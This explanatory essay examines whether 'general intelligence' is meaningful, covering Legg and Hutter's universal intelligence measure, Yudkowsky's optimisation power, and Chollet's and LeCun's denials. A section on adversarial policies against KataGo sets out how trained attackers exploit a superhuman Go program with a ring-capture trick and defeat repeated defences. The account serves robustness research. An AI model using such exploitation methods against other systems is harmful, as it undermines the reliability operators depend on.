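# General intelligence, narrow optimisation, and whether "intelligence in the abstract" means anything

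## What is the dispute about intelligence in the abstract?

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether intelligence is one thing that very different beings can have more or less of. People often compare one another's intelligence, and they extend the comparison to dogs, octopuses and computer programs. Some theorists think a good definition can make such comparisons exact, because there is a fact about how well any agent achieves goals across a wide range of situations. Others hold that intelligence is always skill at the particular life an animal or machine leads, and that "general intelligence" refers to nothing. The question has some practical importance because AI companies describe their aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI). When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser (2026), in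 *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential.

The current argument goes back to 2007, when the computer scientists Legg and Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence meant to cover people, animals and machines. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), drew out what a number of experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common and turned it into a single mathematical measure. Ten years later François Chollet, who created the Keras software for deep learning, published an essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design ever better successors. His own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins, "Intelligence is situational — there is no such thing as general intelligence." Eliezer Yudkowsky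 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied in public that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors argued at length against general intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), urging AI researchers to pursue fast adaptation instead of generality.

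### Agents, environments and rewards

Much of the argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. Legg and Hutter explain it with a game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, a player guesses how many will show heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing if it is wrong, and then the next round begins.

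The player is the *agent*, anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The guesses are the actions, and the number of heads on the table is the observation. Whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the *environment*. It responds to the agent's actions with further observations and with *reward*, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is (here, a dollar or nothing). The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The payout rule is part of the environment, so the environment determines what counts as success. If the house began to pay for wrong guesses, that would count as a new environment, even though the coins would fall as before. A *task* is an environment together with its rule for success, so in the formal work "task" and "environment" mean the same thing.

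With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. A player who always guesses "one" therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, twice as much as with either other guess. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and always guessing "one" earns an average of only 18 cents. A player who doesn't know which coins are being used has to *learn*, that is, change the guess based on the results so far.

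How well this goes depends on the player's *prior*, the weight given to each possibility before any evidence. MIRI's reply to Chollet compares two priors for coin tosses. The first treats every rate of heads, from never to always, as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) chance of heads. If the game's two coins share the same bias and both land heads in the first two rounds, then M is 4 and N is 0, so the next toss has a 5/6 chance of heads. The chance that both coins land heads in the next round is 5/6 × 6/7, or 5/7, so the player should guess "two". The second prior gives equal weight to every possible sequence of heads and tails, which makes learning impossible. Under this prior, a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as a thousand heads followed by another head, so the player goes on expecting 50-50 for ever. An agent can learn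 only if its prior favours some environments over others, and much of the later argument depends on this fact.

Someone can also be good at learning without yet having much skill. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do very little, is as intelligent as an adult. They side with learning, because they think handling a hard problem immediately depends on experience. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same split among definitions of AGI, some of which concern what a system can do without further learning and others what it can learn to do.

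### Four meanings of the phrase

"Intelligence in the abstract" may mean something that an agent has independently of any environment, as a stone has mass. This can be called *environment-free intelligence*. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in this way without having any objective, but they drop the idea because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would make no practical difference. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, regards the idea as a fallacy. According to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she objected that human intelligence, at least, depends on motives such as curiosity and on objectives such as cooperation. Chollet attacked a similar picture, the "brain in jar". Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major technical writer on the subject who thought that problem-solving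 could go on independently of a situation. Almost no one seems to defend environment-free intelligence, so refuting it settles little.

Legg and Hutter define an agent's *universal intelligence* as the reward it can expect, summed over every environment whose behaviour a computer program could specify, with simpler environments counting for more. The resulting single number describes the agent itself, even though it is defined through environments, just as a glass in a cupboard is fragile even though people define fragility by what happens when something strikes the glass. A machine that plays superb chess and does nothing else scores very low, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments and is complicated enough to count for fairly little.

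Most people who defend general intelligence have in mind *world-range generality*, which covers only the environments that the actual world is likely to offer. Yudkowsky's example is that human beings can function on the Moon. Natural selection never prepared anyone for it, but the Moon resembles the Earth in the ways that matter, because past experience is still a guide to the future there. People would do badly in a universe where the future bore no compact relation to the past, but Yudkowsky does not think this matters for any practical question about AI. The page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same position. It says that human intelligence is "not universal" but is far more general than a chess computer's, and that generality comes in degrees. It also concedes that nobody has a mature formal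 theory of generality, or a way of quantifying environments and challenges that would supply one.

World-range generality concerns the breadth of a system's abilities, which is separate from their level. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but extremely narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, they were already general.

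Finally, the range may be the tasks that people manage, which we can call *human-range generality*. Many definitions of AGI take this form. Goldfeder and colleagues quote several, including one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that requires a machine to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The human range is convenient because examiners already know how to test it, but it is an odd standard to choose. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) notes that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and asks why they are not the standard. LessWrong's entry *general intelligence* makes the related point that a mind without the special equipment people evolved for running, throwing and outwitting each other might be weaker than a human one overall and still be able to learn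 a huge variety of things. The entry also distinguishes general intelligence from IQ and from the general factor, or g, which psychologists infer from positive correlations among people's scores on different tests. The general factor describes differences among people, whereas the entry is about what separates people from chimpanzees.

The last three meanings differ mainly in the range of tasks they cover, and the narrower ranges appear to fit inside the wider ones. Human tasks are a small part of the tasks found in the world, which also include sensing electric fields in water, something some fish do well. The tasks found in the world are in turn a small part of those a program could specify, provided that physics is computable, and Legg and Hutter see no evidence that it isn't. An agent can therefore be very general over one range and perform very badly over the next wider one.

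### Three denials

People who reject general intelligence may be denying any of three things, and often they deny more than one in the same breath.

One denial, which may be called *no best agent*, is the claim that no agent is best at everything. It is hard to dispute. LessWrong's entry constructs a counterexample by scrambling a long random string with a function that no one can feasibly reverse. A tiny program that stores the original string can output it, while a vastly more capable agent without access to the program cannot. The no-free-lunch theorem is a related but more sweeping result. It states that all search or learning methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Chollet cited the theorem against general intelligence in 2017, and so do Goldfeder and colleagues. Hassabis grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

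Another denial, from Goldfeder and colleagues, is that "human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way". They argue that people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and at learning similar tasks, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In podcast remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), LeCun said that people are general over the problems they can imagine, but that there are many problems they cannot imagine. *Specialised humans* is a fair label for this view. Whether it is true depends partly on facts about people and partly on the range of tasks one has in mind.

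The remaining denial is about what words mean. On the *situated view*, it makes no sense to call something intelligent without saying where it is, what body it has, and what tools and companions it has around it. Barack and Jaegle (2022) state this view most clearly in *Extended Intelligence*. They hold that no agent is intelligent on its own, and that "A is intelligent" is shorthand for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X may include other agents, language and technology as well as physical surroundings. They conclude that the notion of a truly general AI is incoherent unless someone qualifies "general".

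These denials are logically independent, as a small invented case can show. The page on general intelligence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, and Beth studies the map. Suppose that both go to work for a delivery firm with customers in ten towns, that Beth has maps of all ten, and that the average delivery takes them this long:

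| Driver | Home town | Each of the nine other towns | Average over ten towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who memorised the home routes | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Beth, who reads maps | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 29.5 minutes |

Alice is the better driver at home and Beth is better elsewhere, so neither is best everywhere. But only Beth is a general driver over the ten towns. So *no best agent* can be true even if the charge of specialisation is false. Fast Company reports LeCun's critics making essentially this argument, that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a calculator.

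Suppose the firm now hires Carla, who has memorised the home routes and reads maps faster than Beth. She needs 18 minutes at home and 28 elsewhere, so the ten towns now have a best agent. This doesn't refute the situated view, because Carla would be as lost as anyone else without maps or street signs. Its adherents will credit the deliveries to Carla together with her maps and the towns' signposts.

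The range can be widened once more to include every possible network of passages, even unlit caves, which bats can navigate but delivery drivers cannot. Over this range all three drivers are specialists, the counterpart of *specialised humans*. It still seems to make sense to give each driver a single score over the whole range, provided someone has decided how much each network counts. If so, the drivers are all specialists and yet the situated view is false, at least in the strict form that forbids comparing agents across contexts. Barack and Jaegle can reply that Legg and Hutter's measure is one more particular task with a particular context, which they do not call incoherent. But then a whole range of environments can serve as the X in "A-in-X", and the situated view allows for universal intelligence as long as those who use the measure say what they are averaging over.

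Slogans obscure how people in the dispute combine these claims. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment, and they stress how few environments people can cope with. Human plans quickly fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, for example. They still consider general intelligence real and a matter of degree, but they reject putting a single number on it because they see no non-arbitrary way to weight so many goals and environments against each other. Hassabis calls the brain general in the sense that a system of its kind could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That covers the same enormous range as universal intelligence, but it concerns what a learner could eventually manage and leaves out how much reward it would collect along the way. His claim is therefore compatible with Goldfeder and colleagues'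 assertion that the brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the memory and years a person actually has.

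## What separates a narrow optimiser from a general intelligence?

An *optimiser* is any process that steers toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Alice and Beth are optimisers when they look for quick routes, and so is a chess program when it searches for winning moves. Natural selection is also an optimiser, although it has no mind, because over time it produces bodies that are good at reproducing. A *narrow optimiser* does well on one kind of problem and fails when the problem changes. It may be extremely strong at that one problem, so strength and breadth need to be treated separately, and strength is easier to measure.

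### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of strength in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have come about, rank them by the optimiser's preferences, and work out what share of them are at least as good as the one it reached. The smaller the share, the smaller the target it hit. Optimisation power is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of that share:

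power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a delivery driver has 1,024 possible routes. The quickest is one outcome in 2^10, so taking it scores 10 bits. The second-quickest scores 9 bits, and a route halfway down the ranking scores 1. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits corresponds to roughly one outcome in a million. A driver who picks routes at random will sometimes be lucky and will average about 1.4 bits, so a low score isn't evidence of skill.

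The calculation requires a preference ordering. If the driver is a tourist who wants the longest ride, all 1,024 routes are at least as good as the quickest one, so the quickest scores 0 bits. An observer who doesn't know the preferences has to infer them, and may find goals where there are none. Thirty heads in a row would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted heads, but a two-headed coin is a simpler explanation. Yudkowsky therefore describes a system as optimising only when there is no better description of it.

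The calculation also requires a way of counting outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, uses the probability of each outcome by default, for example if the agent had done nothing. Suppose an aimless driver would follow the main road half the time, and the main road is also the quickest route. Taking it is then worth 1 bit instead of 10. A reader commenting on the review observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The review tries to correct this by using numerical values instead of ranks, but anyone can then make the score as low as they like by adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening.

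Even with those choices settled, the measure does not capture breadth. A program that finds chess wins as rare as one in a trillion trillion scores about 80 bits, even if it can do nothing else. Yudkowsky was aware of this, and told a commenter that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

In the same post he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means that a system's optimisation power is judged against the resources it uses. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of moves a second, while Kasparov could consider only a few. The two were fairly evenly matched, so by this standard Kasparov was much more efficient. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing power by "resources"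 makes little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task changes as each input changes, and he thought it hard to say which inputs should count as intelligence. His objection seems right, at least for any attempt to measure efficiency with a single number, because computing time, electricity and years of practice have no common unit.

The "cross-domain" part of Yudkowsky's definition separates Kasparov from Deep Blue. Yudkowsky gave no formula for it and relied on examples, which illustrate several abilities that usually occur together in people but need not elsewhere.

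If the organisers of a match announced that morning that pawns may also move backwards, Kasparov would still be able to play, though worse than usual. Deep Blue would go on searching through games of ordinary chess until its engineers altered it. Yudkowsky's own example is more drastic. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes far less optimisation than a chess game, but Deep Blue could not resist it because it could not model the part of the world in which the kick happens.

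Programs that learn their own strategies can be brittle as well. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested small agents trained by *self-play*, meaning practice against themselves, on simplified poker and other games. Agents built with five different learning algorithms did worse when an adversary removed some of their available actions, across seven environments. In one family of poker games, targeted removals were 2.2 times as damaging as random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as damaging in a game with 5,531. The agents' failure to recover with longer training is stronger evidence of brittleness, since losing the best moves would hurt any player.

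*Transfer* means using something learned in one domain in another. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. A person can watch both animals and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. People build close equivalents of hives, dams and a great many other things animals make, although natural selection never adapted them to make any of these in particular. People also accumulate skills across generations by passing them on through speech and writing, whereas what a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies.

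A general intelligence can also take up new goals. A grandmaster who sits down to play a small child may then decide to try to lose without the child noticing, and he uses nearly everything he knows about chess to do it. Deep Blue could not have switched to trying to lose when asked, although its engineers could have built a machine with that goal.

A closely related ability is inventing *subgoals*, things worth achieving only because they lead to something else. Chess programs pursue subgoals in a sense, since a search for checkmate may involve winning a queen first, but all of these subgoals lie within the game. Yudkowsky's example from outside any game is deflecting an asteroid on course for the Earth, which he says people could do with a can of black paint if they had enough warning. The paint would change how sunlight pushes on the asteroid, which would slowly change its path. Nobody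 has an inborn desire to paint asteroids. Painting one becomes a goal only after someone works out a chain of causes that runs through several sciences.

Finding out in advance what a design will do takes *foresight*, and natural selection shows that an optimiser can be broad without having any. It produced the bee and the beaver, and its range far exceeds any animal's because it works on anything that affects reproduction, however indirectly. But it finds out what a design does only when real organisms live and die with it. Yudkowsky says that it needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce complex new designs, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. It also doesn't avoid future disasters. A gene that helps its carriers outbreed their neighbours can spread even if it will eventually wipe out the population,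 and gene pools do evolve to extinction.

### The digger wasp

The best-known example of narrowness in an animal is a story about a wasp. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, a female *Sphex* wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold and goes inside to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she comes out, drags it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. On one occasion she did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

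In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony began dragging the cricket straight in, some after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a related wasp. She dragged her prey straight in after five removals on the first day and four on the next, and on the last day after running back inside seven times. The book from which Wooldridge seems to have taken the story mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left it out.

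Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test in 1985, moving the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different positions near the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the burrow visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. Keijzer reports that other species go inside to turn round. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends found that one digger wasp could look after several nests, using a single inspection of each to decide how many caterpillars to bring it for the rest of the day or longer.

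Twelve of the 31 wasps is still a large share to behave rigidly, and none of this means a wasp could build a dam. But the story doesn't prove that insect behaviour is a fixed program, although people have used it as proof. The same species, and sometimes the same wasp, can be stuck in a routine on one trial and depart from it on another, so one failure on an odd test is poor evidence about the overall range of an animal's behaviour.

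### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Machines offer a cleaner case, because their designers know exactly what they built in. DeepMind's series of game-playing programs shows what happens when designers build in less and less. The first, AlphaGo, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It began by learning from a large collection of human games, and it used board features that its designers had worked out beforehand. Its three main successors did not use human games.

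| Program | What the designers supplied | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules of Go, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent | Go | After three days of self-play, beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | The rules of each game | Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish |
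| MuZero (2020) | The legal moves in the current position, but no rules for looking ahead | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games | Matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record for average score on the Atari games |

AlphaZero needs the rules to look ahead, because they determine what position each move would lead to. MuZero learns from its own experience to predict the consequences that matter for play, so it could also learn video games, whose rules nobody had written out for it in usable form.

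Over the series, the learning method became much more general, but the players it produced did not. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that plays chess can't play shogi. Whether AlphaZero is narrow therefore depends on whether the name refers to the training procedure or to the finished player. Even the procedure is narrow by human standards, because it needs a clear score and an enormous number of practice games, and it carries nothing over from one game to the next.

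In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that there is no sharp distinction between Go and the more general problems people solve. Humans built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days without using any of it. Yudkowsky asks why self-play should work for Go and not for more general problems, since human civilisation also taught itself. The analogy supports the view that general skills can be learned, but a Go program learns with a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner, and civilisations have neither for most of what they learn.

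### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that even a superhuman Go program may not have mastered Go. They trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. This training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

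In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all of its 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It won 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move.

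The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. So even within one game with fixed rules, players don't always form a single ranking from worse to better. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

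KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested stronger versions of this defence. They also tried nine alternating rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. Fresh attackers got through each time:

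| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped somewhat. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when that network searched 65,536 steps per move. But nearly all the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human defender. One attack used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and it won 91% of games at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural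 network with a vision transformer, a quite different type, and the ring attack worked on that too. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong Go programs that are vulnerable to the ring attack.

With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays against an opponent with its own habits may learn a way of judging groups that works against that opponent but fails badly against others. A new opponent is a new environment, even if the rules stay the same, so KataGo mastered only some of the environments that Go includes.

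A person who has lost one ring of stones will watch for rings in the next game, and experts can easily tell beginners how to defend against the attack. KataGo could not learn between games, but that was because the researchers had frozen it. Nobody has ever been able to practise against a frozen copy of a human champion, so it is hard to know how many such weaknesses people have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into bizarre errors, pointing out that optical illusions fool everyone and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

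### Kind or degree

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". Every system has some generality and is narrow in some respects. The DeepMind series fits this view well. AlphaGo Zero played only Go, but AlphaZero played three games and MuZero played sixty, with less built in at each step.

MIRI's reply to Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree, and illustrates this by ranking some rules for predicting coin tosses. The narrowest rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Another rule starts by treating every rate of heads as equally likely. After a couple of hundred tosses it does almost as well with that coin, and it can also learn that a different coin lands heads 7% of the time. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, this rule only learns to give heads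 a one-in-three chance on each toss, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss correctly.

These rules can be ranked by breadth, but more data of the same kind will not make a rule broader. Even a million tosses would not enable the second rule to detect the repeating pattern, because it cannot represent one. KataGo's trouble with rings may have the same cause, given how many examples its developers supplied. So systems whose breadth differs by degree can still work in fundamentally different ways.

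Yudkowsky seems to see the difference between people and other animals as closer to one of kind. He says a tiger can chase a man up a tree and wait for him at the bottom, but is helpless against poisoned meat, which it has no way to learn about. One reader replied in October 2008 that people swallow poisoned meat too, in the form of economic bubbles and opaque mortgage-backed securities. Yudkowsky answered that a buyer is capable of understanding a bad security, and can fight back "if it thinks of doing so". That is a real difference from the tiger, but it lies in how often a defence is available and how quickly someone finds it, which are both matters of degree.

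Optimisers also differ in abilities other than breadth, such as foresight. Natural selection has enormous range and no foresight, while Deep Blue looked far ahead in a single game. Which of the two is more general depends on how much weight each ability gets. Kasparov is easier to compare with Deep Blue, because he was nearly as good at chess and far better at adapting to new rules, taking up new goals and everything else described here. He is the more general of the two unless chess gets almost all the weight.

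## How can intelligence be defined as expected reward across all environments?

Comparisons like the one between Kasparov and Deep Blue require someone to decide which tasks matter and how much. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a formula that fixes both in advance.

### The informal definition

According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), Legg and Hutter based the formula on a survey of some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist W. V. Bingham, for instance, defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg defined it as skill at achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own culture. Legg and Hutter noticed that such definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. The definitions also imply a goal, since success requires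 one, and stress learning, which matters only if the individual doesn't fully know its situation beforehand. Legg and Hutter therefore defined an agent's intelligence as how well it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In this definition, Legg and Hutter deliberately left out mental faculties. Reasoning, planning and memory count only through their effects, so a being with faculties that people lack could also be intelligent. Some psychologists had instead defined intelligence by a faculty; Lewis Terman, for example, defined it as the ability to think abstractly. They objected that Terman's definition only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking.

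### Total reward in one environment

In each round, the environment sends an observation o and a reward r, and the agent responds with an action a. Their history is the string o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. An agent π is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action after each possible history. An environment μ is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. In the two-coin game, a player who always guesses "one" is the π that assigns that guess a probability of 1 after every history. If the coins are fair, μ rewards the guess with probability 1/2. The agent can work in any way internally, so it may be a program or a person pressing buttons.

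The agent's success is the total reward it collects, but rewards can come early or late. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and earns 1.0 a round from then on. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up after 640 rounds and is always ahead after that.

Researchers usually deal with this by *discounting*, which means multiplying a reward that lies i rounds ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, an agent plans about 20 rounds ahead and hardly cares what happens later. Legg and Hutter rejected this approach because any fixed γ sets a horizon, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They decided to admit only environments whose rewards can never add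 up to more than 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) describe an environment in which a ball appears at random in one of three cells and a robot presses one of three buttons. Pressing the matching button earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. A robot that always presses the same button is right a third of the time, so its value (its expected total reward) is 1/3, while a robot that follows the ball has a value of 1. Half of the available reward depends on the first press. Other environments may give no reward for a thousand rounds, so whether haste or patience does better depends on when each environment gives its rewards.

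### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter wanted as wide a range of environments as possible, but they included only *computable* ones, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Such an environment may still involve chance. For example, a very short program can output the probability that a fair coin lands heads, even though no program can predict the tosses. Most of the environments they excluded have no finite description and little structure to learn.

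Some computable environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them. If they all had the same weight, the weights would add up to infinity, unless each weight was zero, in which case every agent would score zero. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) makes the same point by noting that no uniform probability distribution exists over the whole numbers. The unequal weighting is also why Legg and Hutter say that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure.

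To decide which ones, they turned to *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Examiners accept only 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

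An agent that follows Occam's razor can still fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. He hands over the note if the player says "yes" and keeps it if the player says "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but the man shoots anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even though it will sometimes fail. Giving simpler environments more weight does this. It also builds particular expectations into the definition of intelligence, but some such choice is hard to avoid because an agent with no expectations can't learn.

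Simplicity can be measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero over and over. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities, and it depends to some extent on the reference machine.

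A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that behaves in extremely intricate ways but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor concerns how simple a hypothesis is, not how hard it would be to act well if the hypothesis were true.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, since the bit could have been either 0 or 1. An environment of complexity K therefore has a weight of 2^(−K). To get an agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), one multiplies its value in every environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results:

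Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

### A case with three environments

Suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6, and that a specialist and a generalist had these values in them:

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
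| C | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.047 | 0.219 |

The specialist's sum is 0.1/4 + 0.1/16 + 1.0/64, or about 0.047, and the generalist's is more than four times as large. Their unweighted averages would be much closer, at 0.40 and 0.57. The weighting widens the gap because the specialist does well only in the most complex environment, which has the smallest weight.

If that talent lay in environment A instead, the specialist would have values of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, and its sum of 0.258 would beat the generalist's. So a high score does not guarantee breadth if a few simple environments have most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think that the full measure has this problem. By their rough estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have about 95% of the weight. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above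 is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere. The size of the imbalance depends on the programming language. In the language that Legg and Veness later used for a test, programs of up to ten symbols made up almost 40% of the usable environments, which leaves most of the weight to longer programs.

### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked their formula by ranking some agents whose order seems obvious. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest. It collects some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit any pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess. A very basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation, then takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

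The table learner misses some simple patterns. In one environment, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round and earns a reward only if the choice differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the learner never learns this because it keeps no record of its previous action. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds does learn to alternate.

That learner also fails on a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down and earns sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. Over the first two rounds, resting earns a total of 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while a planner that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

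Legg and Hutter argue that each of these learners generally outscores the one before it, because it can pick up every regularity its predecessor can, and more. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. A bigger table takes longer to fill, and in environments that give most of their reward in the early rounds, a slow learner could lose more than it gains.

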